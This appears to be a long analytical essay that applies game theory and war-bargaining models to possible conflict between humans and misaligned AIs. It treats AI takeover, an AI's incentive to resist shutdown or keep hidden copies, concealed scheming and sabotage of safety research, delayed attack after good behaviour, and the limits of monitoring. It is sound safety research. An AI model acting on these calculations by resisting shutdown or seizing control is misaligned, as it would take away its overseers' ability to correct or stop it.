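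Both sides must also have odds this good when they strike first, which is possible only if striking first gives a very large advantage. Such odds are hard to reconcile with the AI having only moderate power. Humans who could shut an AI down four times out of five would be close to controlling it reliably, and an AI that could defeat unprepared humans four times out of five would be close to having high power.

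Unequal odds can produce a strange equilibrium in which only the weaker side attacks. Let c be 1,000 again, and suppose that a human attack on a peaceful AI succeeds 90 percent of the time, an AI attack on peaceful humans succeeds 65 percent of the time, and humans win 60 percent of mutual wars. The AI expects 3,250 from attacking peaceful humans, slightly more than it expects from peace. If humans attack, it expects 800 from fighting back and 500 from staying peaceful, so attack is its dominant strategy. Humans facing an AI attack expect 1,750 if they only defend themselves and 1,200 if they launch an all-out attack of their own, so in equilibrium the AI attacks and humans only defend themselves.

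### What the thresholds depend on

Two assumptions keep the threshold for a prisoner's dilemma high. One is Salib and Goldstein's assumption that a mutual attack destroys much more than a one-sided attack, which gives a victim more to lose by fighting back. If a mutual attack also destroyed only 1,000, each side would expect 2,500 from mutual war. Fighting back would then be better than staying peaceful whenever w was above 0.5, and attack would be dominant above 0.6 instead of 0.8.

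This also explains why chicken appears in the varied matrix but not in the simple version of Baliga and Sjöström's model of attack, where war does the same harm whether one side or both start it. They get chicken from a different model, in which the aggressive move is to try to seize something and refuse to back down. If both sides try this, the result can be a war that neither chose, so each side has a reason to hold back if it expects the other to try.

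The other assumption is that an attacker who fails loses everything. Suppose instead that failure leaves each side with half of the remaining 5,000. An attacker with a one-in-five chance of winning would then break even, since it would expect 1,000 from victory and 2,000 from failure. Attack would be dominant with w above 0.6, and the game would be chicken between 0.2 and 0.6. An AI that could lose a fight and carry on from a hidden copy would be in roughly this position, as would humans if a failed attempt to shut down an AI led to no serious retaliation. Salib and Goldstein's view that the conflict is all-or-nothing for both sides points toward the higher thresholds.

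### Is the prisoner's dilemma the right choice?

Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it applies so widely, though they accept that chicken or a stag hunt might fit instead. Wide application is a weaker reason than it seems, because Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher most associated with the state of nature, did not describe a prisoner's dilemma, as Baliga and Sjöström point out in a footnote. Hobbes thought most people would prefer peace if they could be sure that others would keep it, but that they cannot be sure because a few people are wicked and nobody can tell who they are. Salib and Goldstein also liken their game to classic models of great-power conflict, citing the opening pages of Jervis, but those pages begin with the stag hunt and then show its matrix beside that of the prisoner's dilemma.

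But a stag hunt can end just as badly. In Baliga and Sjöström's fuller model, each side also has a private cost of attacking that the other cannot observe. Sides with very low costs always attack, while "security-seekers" attack only if they think an attack on them is likely enough. Suppose θ is 0.3 and φ is 0.2, as before, and private costs are spread evenly from 0.08 to 0.29. A side whose cost is below 0.10 attacks whatever the other does, and just under 10 percent of possible opponents fall in this range. The risk of facing one leads sides with costs up to about 0.12 to attack as well, which raises the share of attackers to 19 percent. The next group then finds peace too risky, and the share rises to 27 percent.

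The process continues until every possible player attacks. War is certain, although more than nine in ten of the possible players would have kept the peace with an opponent they trusted. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. They show that it can happen even when the chance of meeting a determined attacker is close to zero, provided that private costs vary enough and that no possible player would rather stay peaceful when sure of being attacked.

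Salib and Goldstein's other reason is that the prisoner's dilemma is the hardest of the three games to escape. This reason is better, at least for the kind of remedy they prefer. Suppose a reform raises the payoff from peace above the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent. This turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where the players still have to trust each other. It makes peace the dominant strategy in chicken and a less risky choice in a stag hunt. A reform strong enough for the prisoner's dilemma should therefore help in the other games too.

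Threats and reassurance do not carry over so well between games. Baliga and Sjöström note that a show of toughness can make an opponent back down in chicken, where a lack of fear causes aggression. In a stag hunt, fear causes aggression, so the same show can start a war. Reassurance does not stop players who would attack anyway, but it may be enough to keep the peace in a stag hunt. A government that prepared for the prisoner's dilemma by making its shutdown plans faster and more secret could frighten an otherwise peaceful AI into attacking.

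Baliga and Sjöström model reassurance by adding a stage in which each side openly decides whether to mobilize, and a side that has not mobilized cannot attack. With the same illustrative numbers, only about 15 percent of possible players mobilize, and the chance of war falls from 100 percent to about 18 percent. Most of the remaining danger comes from players who would attack in any case.

The signal works because each side can see whether the other has mobilized. Armies are hard to hide, but an AI would have to prove that it had no secret copies, and humans would have to prove that they had no secret plan to shut it down. Neither side has an obvious way to prove this, even if both prefer peace.

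## If war destroys value, why would the two sides not settle?

The matrix gives the two sides no way to make a deal. Most opponents can talk before they fight, though, and if a war would destroy things that both want, they have a reason to settle. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two people who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

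To explain a war between rational opponents, one therefore has to show what stopped them from reaching or keeping a deal that both preferred, not only that each hoped to gain by fighting. Goldstein argues that the usual obstacles are disagreement about who would win and an inability to trust the other side's promises, and that both would be unusually serious between humans and AIs.

### The range of possible deals

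In Goldstein's model, a side wins with probability w and the war destroys a share d of the pot. If the pot is worth 1 and the winner takes what is left, war is worth w(1 − d) to that side. With w at 0.5 and d at 0.2, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war, so both do better with any split that gives each of them between 0.4 and 0.6.

In general, a side accepts no less than w(1 − d). Its opponent expects (1 − w)(1 − d) from war and would give up anything beyond that to avoid it, so the first side can get at most w(1 − d) + d. The bargaining range runs from the first side's minimum to its maximum, and its width is d, the share that war would destroy. Goldstein's manuscript misstates the upper end as (1 − w)(1 − d), which would be 0.4 in the example and leave no range.

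What each side owns today determines who is dissatisfied, but it does not change the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose an AI owns nothing and would win a war 30 percent of the time, with d still at 0.2. War is worth 0.24 to the AI and 0.56 to humans. The AI would rather fight than go on with nothing, but both sides would do better than war if humans gave it any share between 0.24 and 0.44. If humans gave it 0.3, they would keep 0.7, well above the 0.56 they could expect on average from war. In this model, the share needed to keep the peace depends on how well the AI could fight, not on what its work is worth or how it deserves to be treated.

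The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the two can divide the pot as finely as they like. The second assumption looks doubtful if the dispute is over whether an AI keeps running. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a deal is possible even if the prize is indivisible. The two sides could draw lots with the same odds that war would give them and avoid the destruction of war. But the loser would have to accept the outcome, and an AI that had lost a draw over its own deletion would have little reason to. Powell concludes that indivisible prizes cause war only through a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it.

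### When striking first pays too well

Fearon illustrates a commitment problem with two gunslingers. Both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim would be dead and unable to punish the broken promise.

Suppose that two equal sides contest the pot and that war destroys 0.2 of it. If a side has a 55 percent chance of winning when it attacks first and a 45 percent chance when it is attacked first, a first strike is worth 0.55 × 0.8, or 0.44. Each side then needs at least 0.44 to keep the peace, so the range of shares both would accept shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.44–0.56. If the gap is 30 percentage points instead of 10, a first strike is worth 0.65 × 0.8, or 0.52, to each side, and no split can give both of them that much.

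Powell's general condition is that a settlement holds only if the first-strike advantage, multiplied by (1 − d), is no more than d, where d is the share of value that war destroys. If d is 0.2, the first-strike advantage can be at most 25 percentage points.

| Share of the pot that war destroys | Largest first-strike advantage that leaves a deal |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 percentage points |
| 0.2 | 25 percentage points |
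| One-third | 50 percentage points |
| 0.5 or more | Any advantage leaves a deal |

The largest first-strike advantage that still allows a settlement is the same whether or not the sides are equally strong. If war destroys 20 percent of the pot, that limit is 25 percentage points. A weak side that wins 30 percent of the time if it strikes first and 5 percent if its opponent does is exactly at the limit. It needs at least 24 percent of the pot to stay peaceful and its opponent needs at least 76 percent, so there is only one split that both would accept.

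The varied matrix in the previous section gives the same answer. A one-sided attack that destroyed 1,000 of 6,000 was worth making against a peaceful opponent if it succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. At 60 percent, the attacker has a 20-point advantage over the victim, whose chance is 40 percent, and that is the limit when war destroys a sixth of the pot.

Even above the limit, both sides would prefer some peaceful split to an actual war, since they cannot both strike first, but no one can enforce the split. Fearon also points out that other kinds of offensive advantage work differently. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range narrows but neither side faces the gunslingers' problem. If new weapons make total victory or defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, war becomes a worse gamble, which may make it rarer.

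Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. European leaders in 1914 had extreme beliefs about the value of moving first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. Fearon thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides prefer to war, which makes other obstacles to a settlement harder to overcome. The years of peace before 1914 are less reassuring for humans and AIs, who have no history of long peace as near-equals.

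### The side that expects to grow weaker

A deal can also fail because one side is gaining strength. Suppose there is a pot worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. War destroys a fifth of whatever is at stake, and whoever wins a war now takes what is left of both pots. Humans would win with probability 0.9 now but only 0.1 later. War now is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humans.

If humans keep the peace, they can get at most the whole first pot now, which is worth 1. Later, the AI can expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, from fighting over the second pot and will not accept less, so humans can get at most 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to them. If the AI sets the terms, as the rising side does in Fearon's model, it can leave humans only the 0.08 they would expect from a late war, and peace is worth only 1.08 to them. In either case, humans do better by attacking now.

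The attack leaves the two sides with a combined 1.6 instead of 2, of which the AI can expect 0.16. Suppose the AI offered humans the whole first pot and 0.6 of the second. Humans would have 1.6 and the AI 0.4, so both would be better off than in a war. But when the second pot arrived, the AI could expect 0.72 from fighting and would have no reason to accept 0.4. Humans can foresee this, so the offer is worthless to them even if the AI makes it sincerely.

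Fearon concludes that a declining side may start a preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival to attack. He also concludes that such a war does not require a misunderstanding, since both sides in his model agree exactly about who is stronger and when. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone, but it would have had a strong incentive to break that promise once it was stronger.

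How large a shift in power must be to make war certain depends on how much of the future is at stake. With only two pots, humans are certain to attack only if their later chance of winning falls below 0.3. If new pots arrive indefinitely and both sides care enough about the distant future, the limit under Powell's condition is the same as for a first strike. With d at 0.2, a one-time drop of more than 25 points in the humans' chance of winning, from 0.9 to below 0.65, makes war unavoidable.

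Goldstein expects shifts of this kind for three reasons:

- Developers have found that performance improves predictably as they train systems with more data and computing power.
- Some abilities have appeared suddenly instead of growing smoothly.
- AI systems increasingly help to build better AI systems, which could make progress feed on itself.

Goldstein worries most about the second and third, because a fast shift leaves the declining side no time to build up its strength, find allies or negotiate. But the evidence Goldstein cites is about performance on tests, and nobody knows how much military advantage a given improvement would bring. The rising side may also have a reason to attack early. An AI that expected a preventive attack might strike first if surprise improved its odds enough, even though it would do better in a later war.

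Sometimes the two sides are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the refusal led to a war that both governments had wanted to avoid. Goldstein sees bargaining over an AI's off-switch as a dispute of this kind. An AI becomes weaker if it agrees to have one, and humans lose a means of enforcing every other agreement if they agree to remove it. An AI's freedom to improve itself raises the same problem, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

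The two sides may still be able to manage limited shifts in power. Baliga and Sjöström call the danger Ethelred's trap, after the English king whose payments to Danish invaders gave them the means to return. They cite Fearon's result that two sides can avoid the trap through a series of short-term deals if power rises smoothly with resources, because each concession is then too small to be worth a war. Powell adds that if war destroys a share d of the pot, a single concession can make war unavoidable only if it moves the odds by at least d/(1 − d), again 25 points in the example.

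Computing power is easy to hand over in small amounts, so humans and an AI could bargain over it step by step. A working off-switch is harder to divide. If removing it would shift the odds of winning a war by 25 percentage points in one step, a deal to remove it could fail even if a deal to give the AI more computers would succeed.

### Disagreeing about who would win

So far both sides have known the odds, but they may not settle if they are too optimistic about winning. If each of Fearon's two people were sure of winning the fight, each would expect $80 from it, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Milder optimism can also rule out a deal. With d at 0.2, this happens once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent. For example, humans who put their chance at 80 percent would want at least 0.64 of the pot, and an AI that put its own chance at 50 percent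 would want at least 0.4, for a total of 1.04.

Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds of winning a war would be hard to estimate. A score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely an AI is to win. The fighting might take place largely on computer networks, where neither side has a record of past wars to learn from. Some human weapons, such as germs and poison gas, might not harm an AI. Researchers understand little of how AI systems reach their decisions, the systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations, and they may act far faster than people can follow.

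Goldstein acknowledges that both sides might find the odds hard to judge and still reach the same estimate, and so gives three reasons their estimates might differ. AIs and humans may analyze the same data in different ways. Humans may be overconfident, especially if they think of AI as a tool that could never resist them. They would then put their chance of winning at 100 percent and see nothing to negotiate. Each side also has an incentive to bluff.

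By Fearon's standards, only bluffing explains how fully rational opponents could go to war. Two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only if each knows something that the other does not. Even then, both would gain by sharing what they know, unless they had a reason to bluff. Overconfidence and different ways of reasoning may well cause wars, and Fearon suspected that they matter more than secret information about military strength. But neither fits Goldstein's description of the argument as a worst case in which both sides play their best strategies.

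The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows why a side might keep its strength secret. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing explanation would have given away the plan of attack. Similarly, an AI that had found a flaw in the computers guarding it could prove its strength only by revealing the flaw, which humans would then repair.

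Baliga and Sjöström prove that no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace if such secrets matter enough. A strong side will not settle for an average share. But if claiming to be strong were enough to get a larger share, every weak side would do it, so the claim has to carry some risk of war. To illustrate their formula, suppose each side loses a tenth of the pot if they fight, and each side's secret strength can add up to 40 percentage points to its chance of winning. If all levels of strength are equally likely, war breaks out at least a quarter of the time, however the two sides negotiate. If secret strength can add no more than 20 points, they can always keep the peace.

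Uncertainty about an opponent's motives is less likely to lead to war than uncertainty about its strength. If both sides know the odds but not how much the other wants to avoid war, they can divide the disputed resources in proportion to their chances of winning. Each will prefer its share to a war, however strongly or weakly it wants to avoid one. On this account, humans most need to know what an AI could do. Its exact goals matter less, as long as they involve resources that the two sides can divide.

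Powell doubts that missing information explains long wars. After a few years of fighting, each side has usually learned what the other can do, yet many civil wars continue. Learning can also lead to war. British leaders in the 1930s kept making concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted, and they chose to fight once they became convinced that satisfying him would take more than they were willing to give up.

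### Why a war might be hard to limit

Goldstein's remaining concern is how far a war would go once it had begun. Both sides might prefer a limited war, in which they spare each other's cities and fight to improve the terms of a later settlement. Goldstein describes the choice as a stag hunt with these payoffs, with the humans' payoff first:

| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
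| Humans fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Humans fight a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best when both hold back, but a side that thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold back expects 0.2 from either move. With these numbers, each side holds back only if it thinks the other is more likely to hold back than to attack.

Schelling argued that opponents solve such problems with focal points, solutions that stand out to everyone. For example, people who win a prize if they all name the same positive number without consulting each other tend to choose 1. Armies have likewise stopped at a river or a coastline, or fought without gas or nuclear weapons, because each side expected the other to recognize the same limit. Such limits work best when each side can answer a violation in kind.

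Goldstein thinks that humans and AIs would have few such lines. AIs may have no civilians, so humans could not offer to spare them in return for the safety of their own. AIs may also have no territory, and the data centers they run on may be in human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing other humans. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons might matter little to software that has copies in many places. Even tit for tat, in which each side treats the other as it has been treated, requires some way to tell which actions by the two sides are equivalent.

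The argument gives more reason to think that a war could be terrible than that one is likely. In the bargaining model, a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If both sides expected a total war to destroy half of the pot, the range of acceptable deals between equal opponents would widen from 0.4–0.6 to 0.25–0.75, and no first-strike advantage could close it. The lack of focal points would then give both sides a stronger reason to settle before a war, provided they saw the danger.

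Fearon also thought two opponents whose only problem was a stag hunt could solve it by talking. Humans and AIs could at least discuss where the limits should be, and an AI trained on human writing would know the conventions people have used. It is unclear whether either side would keep to them under attack.

### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes remedies for each of these obstacles to settlement. Developers should reduce disagreement about the odds of winning by building better tests of militarily useful abilities, studying how AI systems work internally, running wargames, and designing AIs that analyze evidence as people do. Humans should prevent sudden power shifts by limiting how fast capabilities grow and stopping AIs from improving other AIs. They should also create focal points by making the two sides more alike. They could separate civilian from military AIs, give AIs a territory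 of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster. The list is adapted from a proposal about nuclear war that the physicist Leo Szilard made in 1955.

Other proposals are political. Democracies rarely fight one another, so Goldstein suggests making AIs citizens of existing democracies or helping them form a democratic state. AIs built in different ways, or loyal to different countries, would find it harder to unite against humans. Goldstein also recommends trade, because it raises the value of peace.

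Some of these remedies could ease one problem while worsening another. Better tests would help if both sides were too optimistic. But they could also show humans how quickly their relative power was falling, which could lead humans to start a preventive war even if both sides agreed about who was stronger. A territory for AIs would create a clear border, but it would also give them a base, the kind of power shift that Finland feared. Variety among AIs would weaken them in a war but leave nobody who could sign a peace for all of them.

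A limit on capabilities reduces the power shift itself. In the two-pot example, a limit that kept humans' later chance of winning at 0.4 instead of 0.1 would raise the most they could get from peace from 1.28 to 1.52, above the 1.44 they expect from war. The AI might accept such a limit to avoid an attack. Fearon describes a precedent, the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make similar gains so that they had less reason to attack it.

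### Monitoring and promises that can be checked

Fast monitoring could reduce several of these problems. If humans could detect an attack within minutes, surprise would gain the attacker less. With d at 0.2, cutting the first-strike advantage from 40 points to 20 would make a settlement possible. Frequent inspections could also reveal a rise in an AI's abilities while it was still small, but humans would need a way to stop the rise, such as withholding computers.

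Monitoring has its own dangers. Baliga and Sjöström mention that a faulty warning system could lead a country to fire its missiles, believing that a war had already started. Goldstein worries that the speed of AI decisions would force humans to decide quickly too, and people make more mistakes when they hurry.

Monitoring can also use up so much that war seems the better option. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. In the bargaining model, suppose that peace requires constant monitoring and victory would make it unnecessary. If monitoring uses up more than d of the pot each period, no division of what remains is better for both sides than war.

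An AI might be able to make promises that humans cannot. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AIs that can prove to each other which rules they will follow in negotiation. An AI might commit to a program that accepts no less than half of a resource unless it can prove that the other side would give way completely. Training could build in such a commitment, and tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings could let others verify it. If an AI could prove in this way that it would still accept 0.4 of the second pot after it had grown strong, humans would no longer have a reason to attack preventively.

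The ability to make binding promises can also cause a war. In DiGiovanni's example, one AI commits to demanding 50 percent and the other to demanding 70 percent. Neither can back down, so each does what it had planned to do if talks failed, which may be to fight. An AI might refuse to learn about the other's commitments so that they cannot influence it. DiGiovanni's model covers bargaining between AIs and leaves out promises that are only partly believable, which are the only kind humans can make.

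*Making deals with early schemers*, from Redwood Research, applies Fearon's framework to misaligned AIs that hide their aims from their developers. A company might pay such an AI to reveal its misalignment and stop sabotaging safety research. The main obstacle is that the AI may not trust the company's promise. It cannot sue if the company doesn't pay, and it may forget the negotiation, even though the company will remember everything the AI revealed. It may also know that researchers train AIs on invented facts, and so suspect that the offer is invented too. Redwood Research suggests giving the money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI, so that the AI relies more on the trustees than on the company.

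Humans can compensate for an AI's distrust by offering it more, but only until they would rather fight. The AI that would win a war 30 percent of the time, for example, would accept 0.24 of the pot if it were sure humans would keep their word. If it thought they would do so only half the time, and that it would otherwise get nothing, they would have to offer it 0.48. Humans would rather fight than give up more than 0.44, so the AI's doubt about their honesty would prevent a deal even if the AI itself were perfectly trustworthy.

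### An AI too strong to bargain

Redwood Research concentrates on early systems because they have few alternatives. By its definition, an early AI has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future, and it can expect more capable successors to replace it soon. In the bargaining model, if war destroys 20 percent of the pot (d = 0.2), an AI with a 1 percent chance of winning expects 0.008 of the pot from war. Humans could offer it more than that by giving up less than 1 percent of what they have, even allowing for some distrust.

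Redwood Research warns that a far more powerful AI might ignore the offer and try to take over unless humans offered it a substantial part of the future. In the model, a deal with a very strong opponent is still possible, because the range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as the share that war destroys. But a one-sided war might destroy very little that the AI cared about. If the AI would win 99 percent of the time and war would destroy 1 percent of the pot, the AI would leave humans at most about 2 percent to avoid fighting. A first-strike advantage or a disagreement about the odds of just over one percentage point would then rule out any deal.

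## When is takeover worth its cost to an AI that may be shut down?

Even an AI that is certain to win may lose something by taking over. Saklakov models how much such an AI would give up to make sure that humans could never switch it off. The AI gains no extra resources by winning, so the model isolates its wish to keep running, which the payoff matrix mixes with other motives.

### The price of safety from shutdown

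Let r be the AI's reward per period, h the chance per period that humans shut it down, γ (gamma) its discount factor, and C the one-time cost of a takeover. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 periods away is worth about 37 percent as much as the same reward now.

If the AI stays under human control, it collects r now and has a 1 − h chance of surviving to collect the next reward. That reward is worth γ(1 − h)r today, the one after it γ²(1 − h)²r, and so on. If the AI takes over, it pays C and earns nothing else in the current period, but then collects r in every later period without risk. The two options are worth:

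- Staying under human control: r / (1 − γ(1 − h))
- Taking over: −C + γr / (1 − γ)

Saklakov defines the confrontation incentive as the second value minus the first. It is positive whenever C, measured in periods of reward, is less than γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

With γ at 0.99 and h at 0.01, a secure future is worth 99 periods of reward and staying under human control is worth 50.25. The AI would give up as much as 48.75 periods of reward to remove a 1 percent risk of shutdown per period. With γ at 0.9 and h at 0.1, the two values are 9 and 5.26, so the AI would give up at most about 3.74, even though the risk is ten times higher.

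If an AI loses only the current period's reward by taking over, takeover is worthwhile when its discount factor γ exceeds 1/(1 + √h), where h is the risk of shutdown per period. This is a simplified form of Saklakov's formula. At a 50 percent risk the threshold is about 0.59, so an AI with γ at 0.5 would not take over, because it would lose a full reward now to protect later ones that it hardly values. At a 1 percent risk the threshold is about 0.91.

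The formula does not support Saklakov's further claim, based on a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, that almost any misaligned AI will sooner or later try to remove the risk of shutdown. The AIs that decline to take over in these examples are misaligned by Saklakov's definition, since nothing in their reward penalizes harm to humans. They decline only because they discount future reward too heavily or would lose too much by taking over.

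How serious the risk in the examples seems also depends on the length of a period. A 1 percent risk per year seems modest, but a 1 percent risk per day gives an AI less than a 3 percent chance of lasting a year. The result depends mainly on how the risk of shutdown compares with the rate at which the AI discounts the future. When the two are equal and small, removing the risk roughly doubles the value of the AI's future.

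### If the takeover can fail

With every takeover certain to succeed, Saklakov's model has no offense-defense balance. It is easy to add one. As an illustration that is not in the paper, suppose that the AI pays C whether or not it wins, and that a failed attempt ends its reward for good. With γ at 0.99 and C equal to one period's reward, the AI needs these odds:

| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of staying under human control | Chance of success at which takeover breaks even |
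|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Takeover never pays |
| 0.1 percent | 91 | 93 percent |
| 1 percent | 50 | 52 percent |
| 5 percent | 17 | 18 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 | 10 percent |

In Saklakov's main example, an AI would need a slightly better than even chance of winning for an attack to be worthwhile, which many moderately powerful AIs would not have. But an AI with a 30 percent chance of winning, which would not attack at a 1 percent risk of shutdown, would attack once that risk rose above about 2.5 percent. AIs have less to lose by attacking when humans shut them down more readily, so stricter oversight deters an attack only if it also lowers the chance of success enough to offset this.

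The possibility of failure also changes when an AI would act. In Saklakov's model, it takes over immediately or never, because delay adds risk and brings no advantage. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if the AI grew more capable over time. Suppose its chance of success is 60 percent now and will be 90 percent in ten periods. With h at 0.01, attacking now is worth 58.4, while waiting to attack is worth 81.2, even with the risk of shutdown while it waits. Good behavior from such an AI would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

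### What happens when humans trust the AI

Saklakov then turns the decision into a game. Humans can trust the AI, which means letting it operate, or preempt it by trying to shut it down. The AI can cooperate or fight. The paper describes most of the payoffs in words, with the humans' payoff first:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | High, high | Very low, value of takeover |
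| Humans preempt | Moderate, 0 | Low, low |

The paper's main theorem is that peace can be an equilibrium only if the confrontation incentive is negative. When the incentive is positive, the AI fights humans who trust it. Humans foresee this and attack first.

The proof is informal and contains two slips. The first is the claim that preemption is the humans' dominant strategy, when in the table they do better by trusting an AI that cooperates. The second is in the case where the incentive is exactly zero. The AI then gains nothing by switching to fight, so mutual peace is still a Nash equilibrium, though a precarious one.

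A larger problem is that the theorem uses the same probability of shutdown even when humans have decided to trust the AI. Saklakov calculates the AI's incentive by comparing takeover with a life in which humans shut it down with probability h in every period. Saklakov acknowledges that an AI expecting an imminent attack would have a stronger incentive to fight, because the expected attack in effect raises h, and by the same reasoning trust should lower h.

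If trust means that humans never shut the AI down, h is zero. The AI then gets the same endless rewards under human control as after a takeover, except that a takeover costs C and forgoes the first reward, r. The incentive to take over is −C − r, which is negative however patient the AI is, so peace is always an equilibrium in this version. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium if an AI under attack does better by fighting than by submitting. The game is then an assurance game like the stag hunt, which fits Saklakov's introduction of it as one with a peaceful and a violent equilibrium.

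Peace may still be hard to reach. If γ is again 0.99, C is again 1, and an AI fighting off a shutdown attempt has an even chance of surviving, then cooperating with trusting humans is worth 100 to the AI and a certain takeover is worth 98. If humans preempt, cooperating is worth 0 and fighting is worth 48.5. The AI would cooperate only if it were at least 96 percent sure that humans trusted it, because it would lose only 2 by attacking trusting humans but 48.5 by cooperating with humans who preempt. If its attack on trusting humans succeeded only 60 percent of the time, it would need to be only 54 percent sure.

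One could defend Saklakov's fixed h by saying that humans can't promise never to shut an AI down. A company that trusts its AI may still shut it down because the company goes bankrupt or builds a better one. If trust reduces h without removing it, the remaining risk has to be very small to deter an AI whose takeover is certain to succeed. With C at 1, it would have to be below about 0.02 percent per period (1 in 4,850). For an AI with a 60 percent chance of success, a risk below 0.7 percent would be low enough. So Saklakov's pessimism is well founded for an AI that cannot lose, but it depends on that assumption much more than is apparent from the theorem.

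### Attacking for security and attacking for gain

Trust works in this model because the AI wants nothing from humans except to be left running. Its reward per period is the same before and after a takeover. In Salib and Goldstein's matrix, by contrast, an attacker also wants the other side's resources.

The literature on the Hobbesian trap treats these motives separately. Baliga and Sjöström quote Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought that many offensive wars were "unjust precautions for the protection of the assailant's own possessions", not attempts to seize someone else's. With h at zero under trust, Saklakov's AI is a security-seeker in Baliga and Sjöström's sense, meaning that it attacks only out of fear.

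A small gain from takeover can be enough to make an AI attack even humans who would never shut it down. Suppose takeover would raise the AI's reward per period by giving it control of more computers. With γ at 0.99, C at 1 and success certain, the AI attacks if the increase is just over 2 percent. If the attack succeeds only 60 percent of the time, the increase has to be about 70 percent. Being able to trust humans removes the AI's security motive, but it may still attack for gain unless the risk or cost of fighting deters it.

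An attack motivated by fear is hard to distinguish from one motivated by gain. Baliga and Sjöström cite the First World War as a common example of a war that began from fear of being struck first, but they also cite the historian Fritz Fischer, who argued that Germany wanted territory and commercial expansion. These explanations conflict even though historians have had the German archives to work with. Humans who caught an AI copying itself to an outside server would see the same act whether the AI feared deletion or wanted more computers, and they would have to decide whether reassurance could help.

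Saklakov's AI faces a small, steady risk of being shut down. At 1 percent per period, it is more likely than not to have been shut down after 69 periods. Its situation also fits neither of the two kinds of war motivated by fear that Baliga and Sjöström distinguish. A preemptive war responds to an imminent attack and a preventive war responds to a decline, and the AI faces neither.

Patience makes the AI in Saklakov's model more dangerous because cooperation exposes everything it values in the future to the risk of shutdown. Patience can have the opposite effect when an AI depends on what humans produce. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. Under some conditions, a patient superintelligence has to pay in advance for goods that it would otherwise steal. In Saklakov's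 model, humans produce nothing that the AI would be worse off without, so it never has this reason to keep them producing.

### The best peaceful option

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a less mathematical account in a 2025 essay on when AIs would seek power. He compares an AI's best "rogue" option with its best peaceful one. The AI's satisfaction is how good the peaceful option is by its own standards. The appeal of the rogue option depends on its chance of success and on three attitudes: ambition (how much the AI values the power it would win), inhibition (how much it dislikes what it would have to do to win), and failure aversion (how much it dislikes trying and failing).

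Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of escaping with $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and live under a false name abroad. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her job is worth 100 to her, the money and life on the run 300, the guilt −40 and getting caught −50. Stealing is then worth half of 260 minus half of 50, or 105, so she steals. If the guilt were −60, stealing would be worth 95 and she would keep her job. Even with the guilt at −40, she wouldn't steal if a raise made her job worth 110.

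Saklakov's model includes satisfaction and ambition, and its cost C can represent inhibition. In that paper, an aligned AI is one for which C is so large that it would never take over. The model has no counterpart to failure aversion because takeover cannot fail in it.

Carlsmith thinks that classic arguments for AI takeover make a similar simplification. They assume a superintelligence that could take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would not need to worry about failing, and it could avoid any method it disliked, so even a slight preference for ruling the world would make takeover rational. Without that assumption, Carlsmith finds it much less clear that takeover would be rational. An earlier version of the essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, adds that the value of taking over depends on how it is done. Someone who would happily accept a flourishing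 kingdom may not want it if they can conquer it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

The essay is also relevant to how patient AIs would be. An AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to acquire power and use it. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the indefinite future, but expects companies to want some that can help a business grow over five years. AIs might also acquire long-term goals nobody intended, for example by interpreting an instruction to be harmless as a duty to minimize harm in the distant future.

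Whether a misaligned AI would find any peaceful option attractive is disputed. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expects the best one to be worth almost nothing to the AI, because its values would barely overlap with those of humans. Saklakov's model instead assumes that the AI earns its full reward under human control. If it earned only a tenth as much there as after a takeover, the minimum chance of success at which it would attempt one would fall from 52 percent to 6 percent. An AI that spends all its time on its owner's purposes might be in that position, which suggests giving it something of its own to lose.

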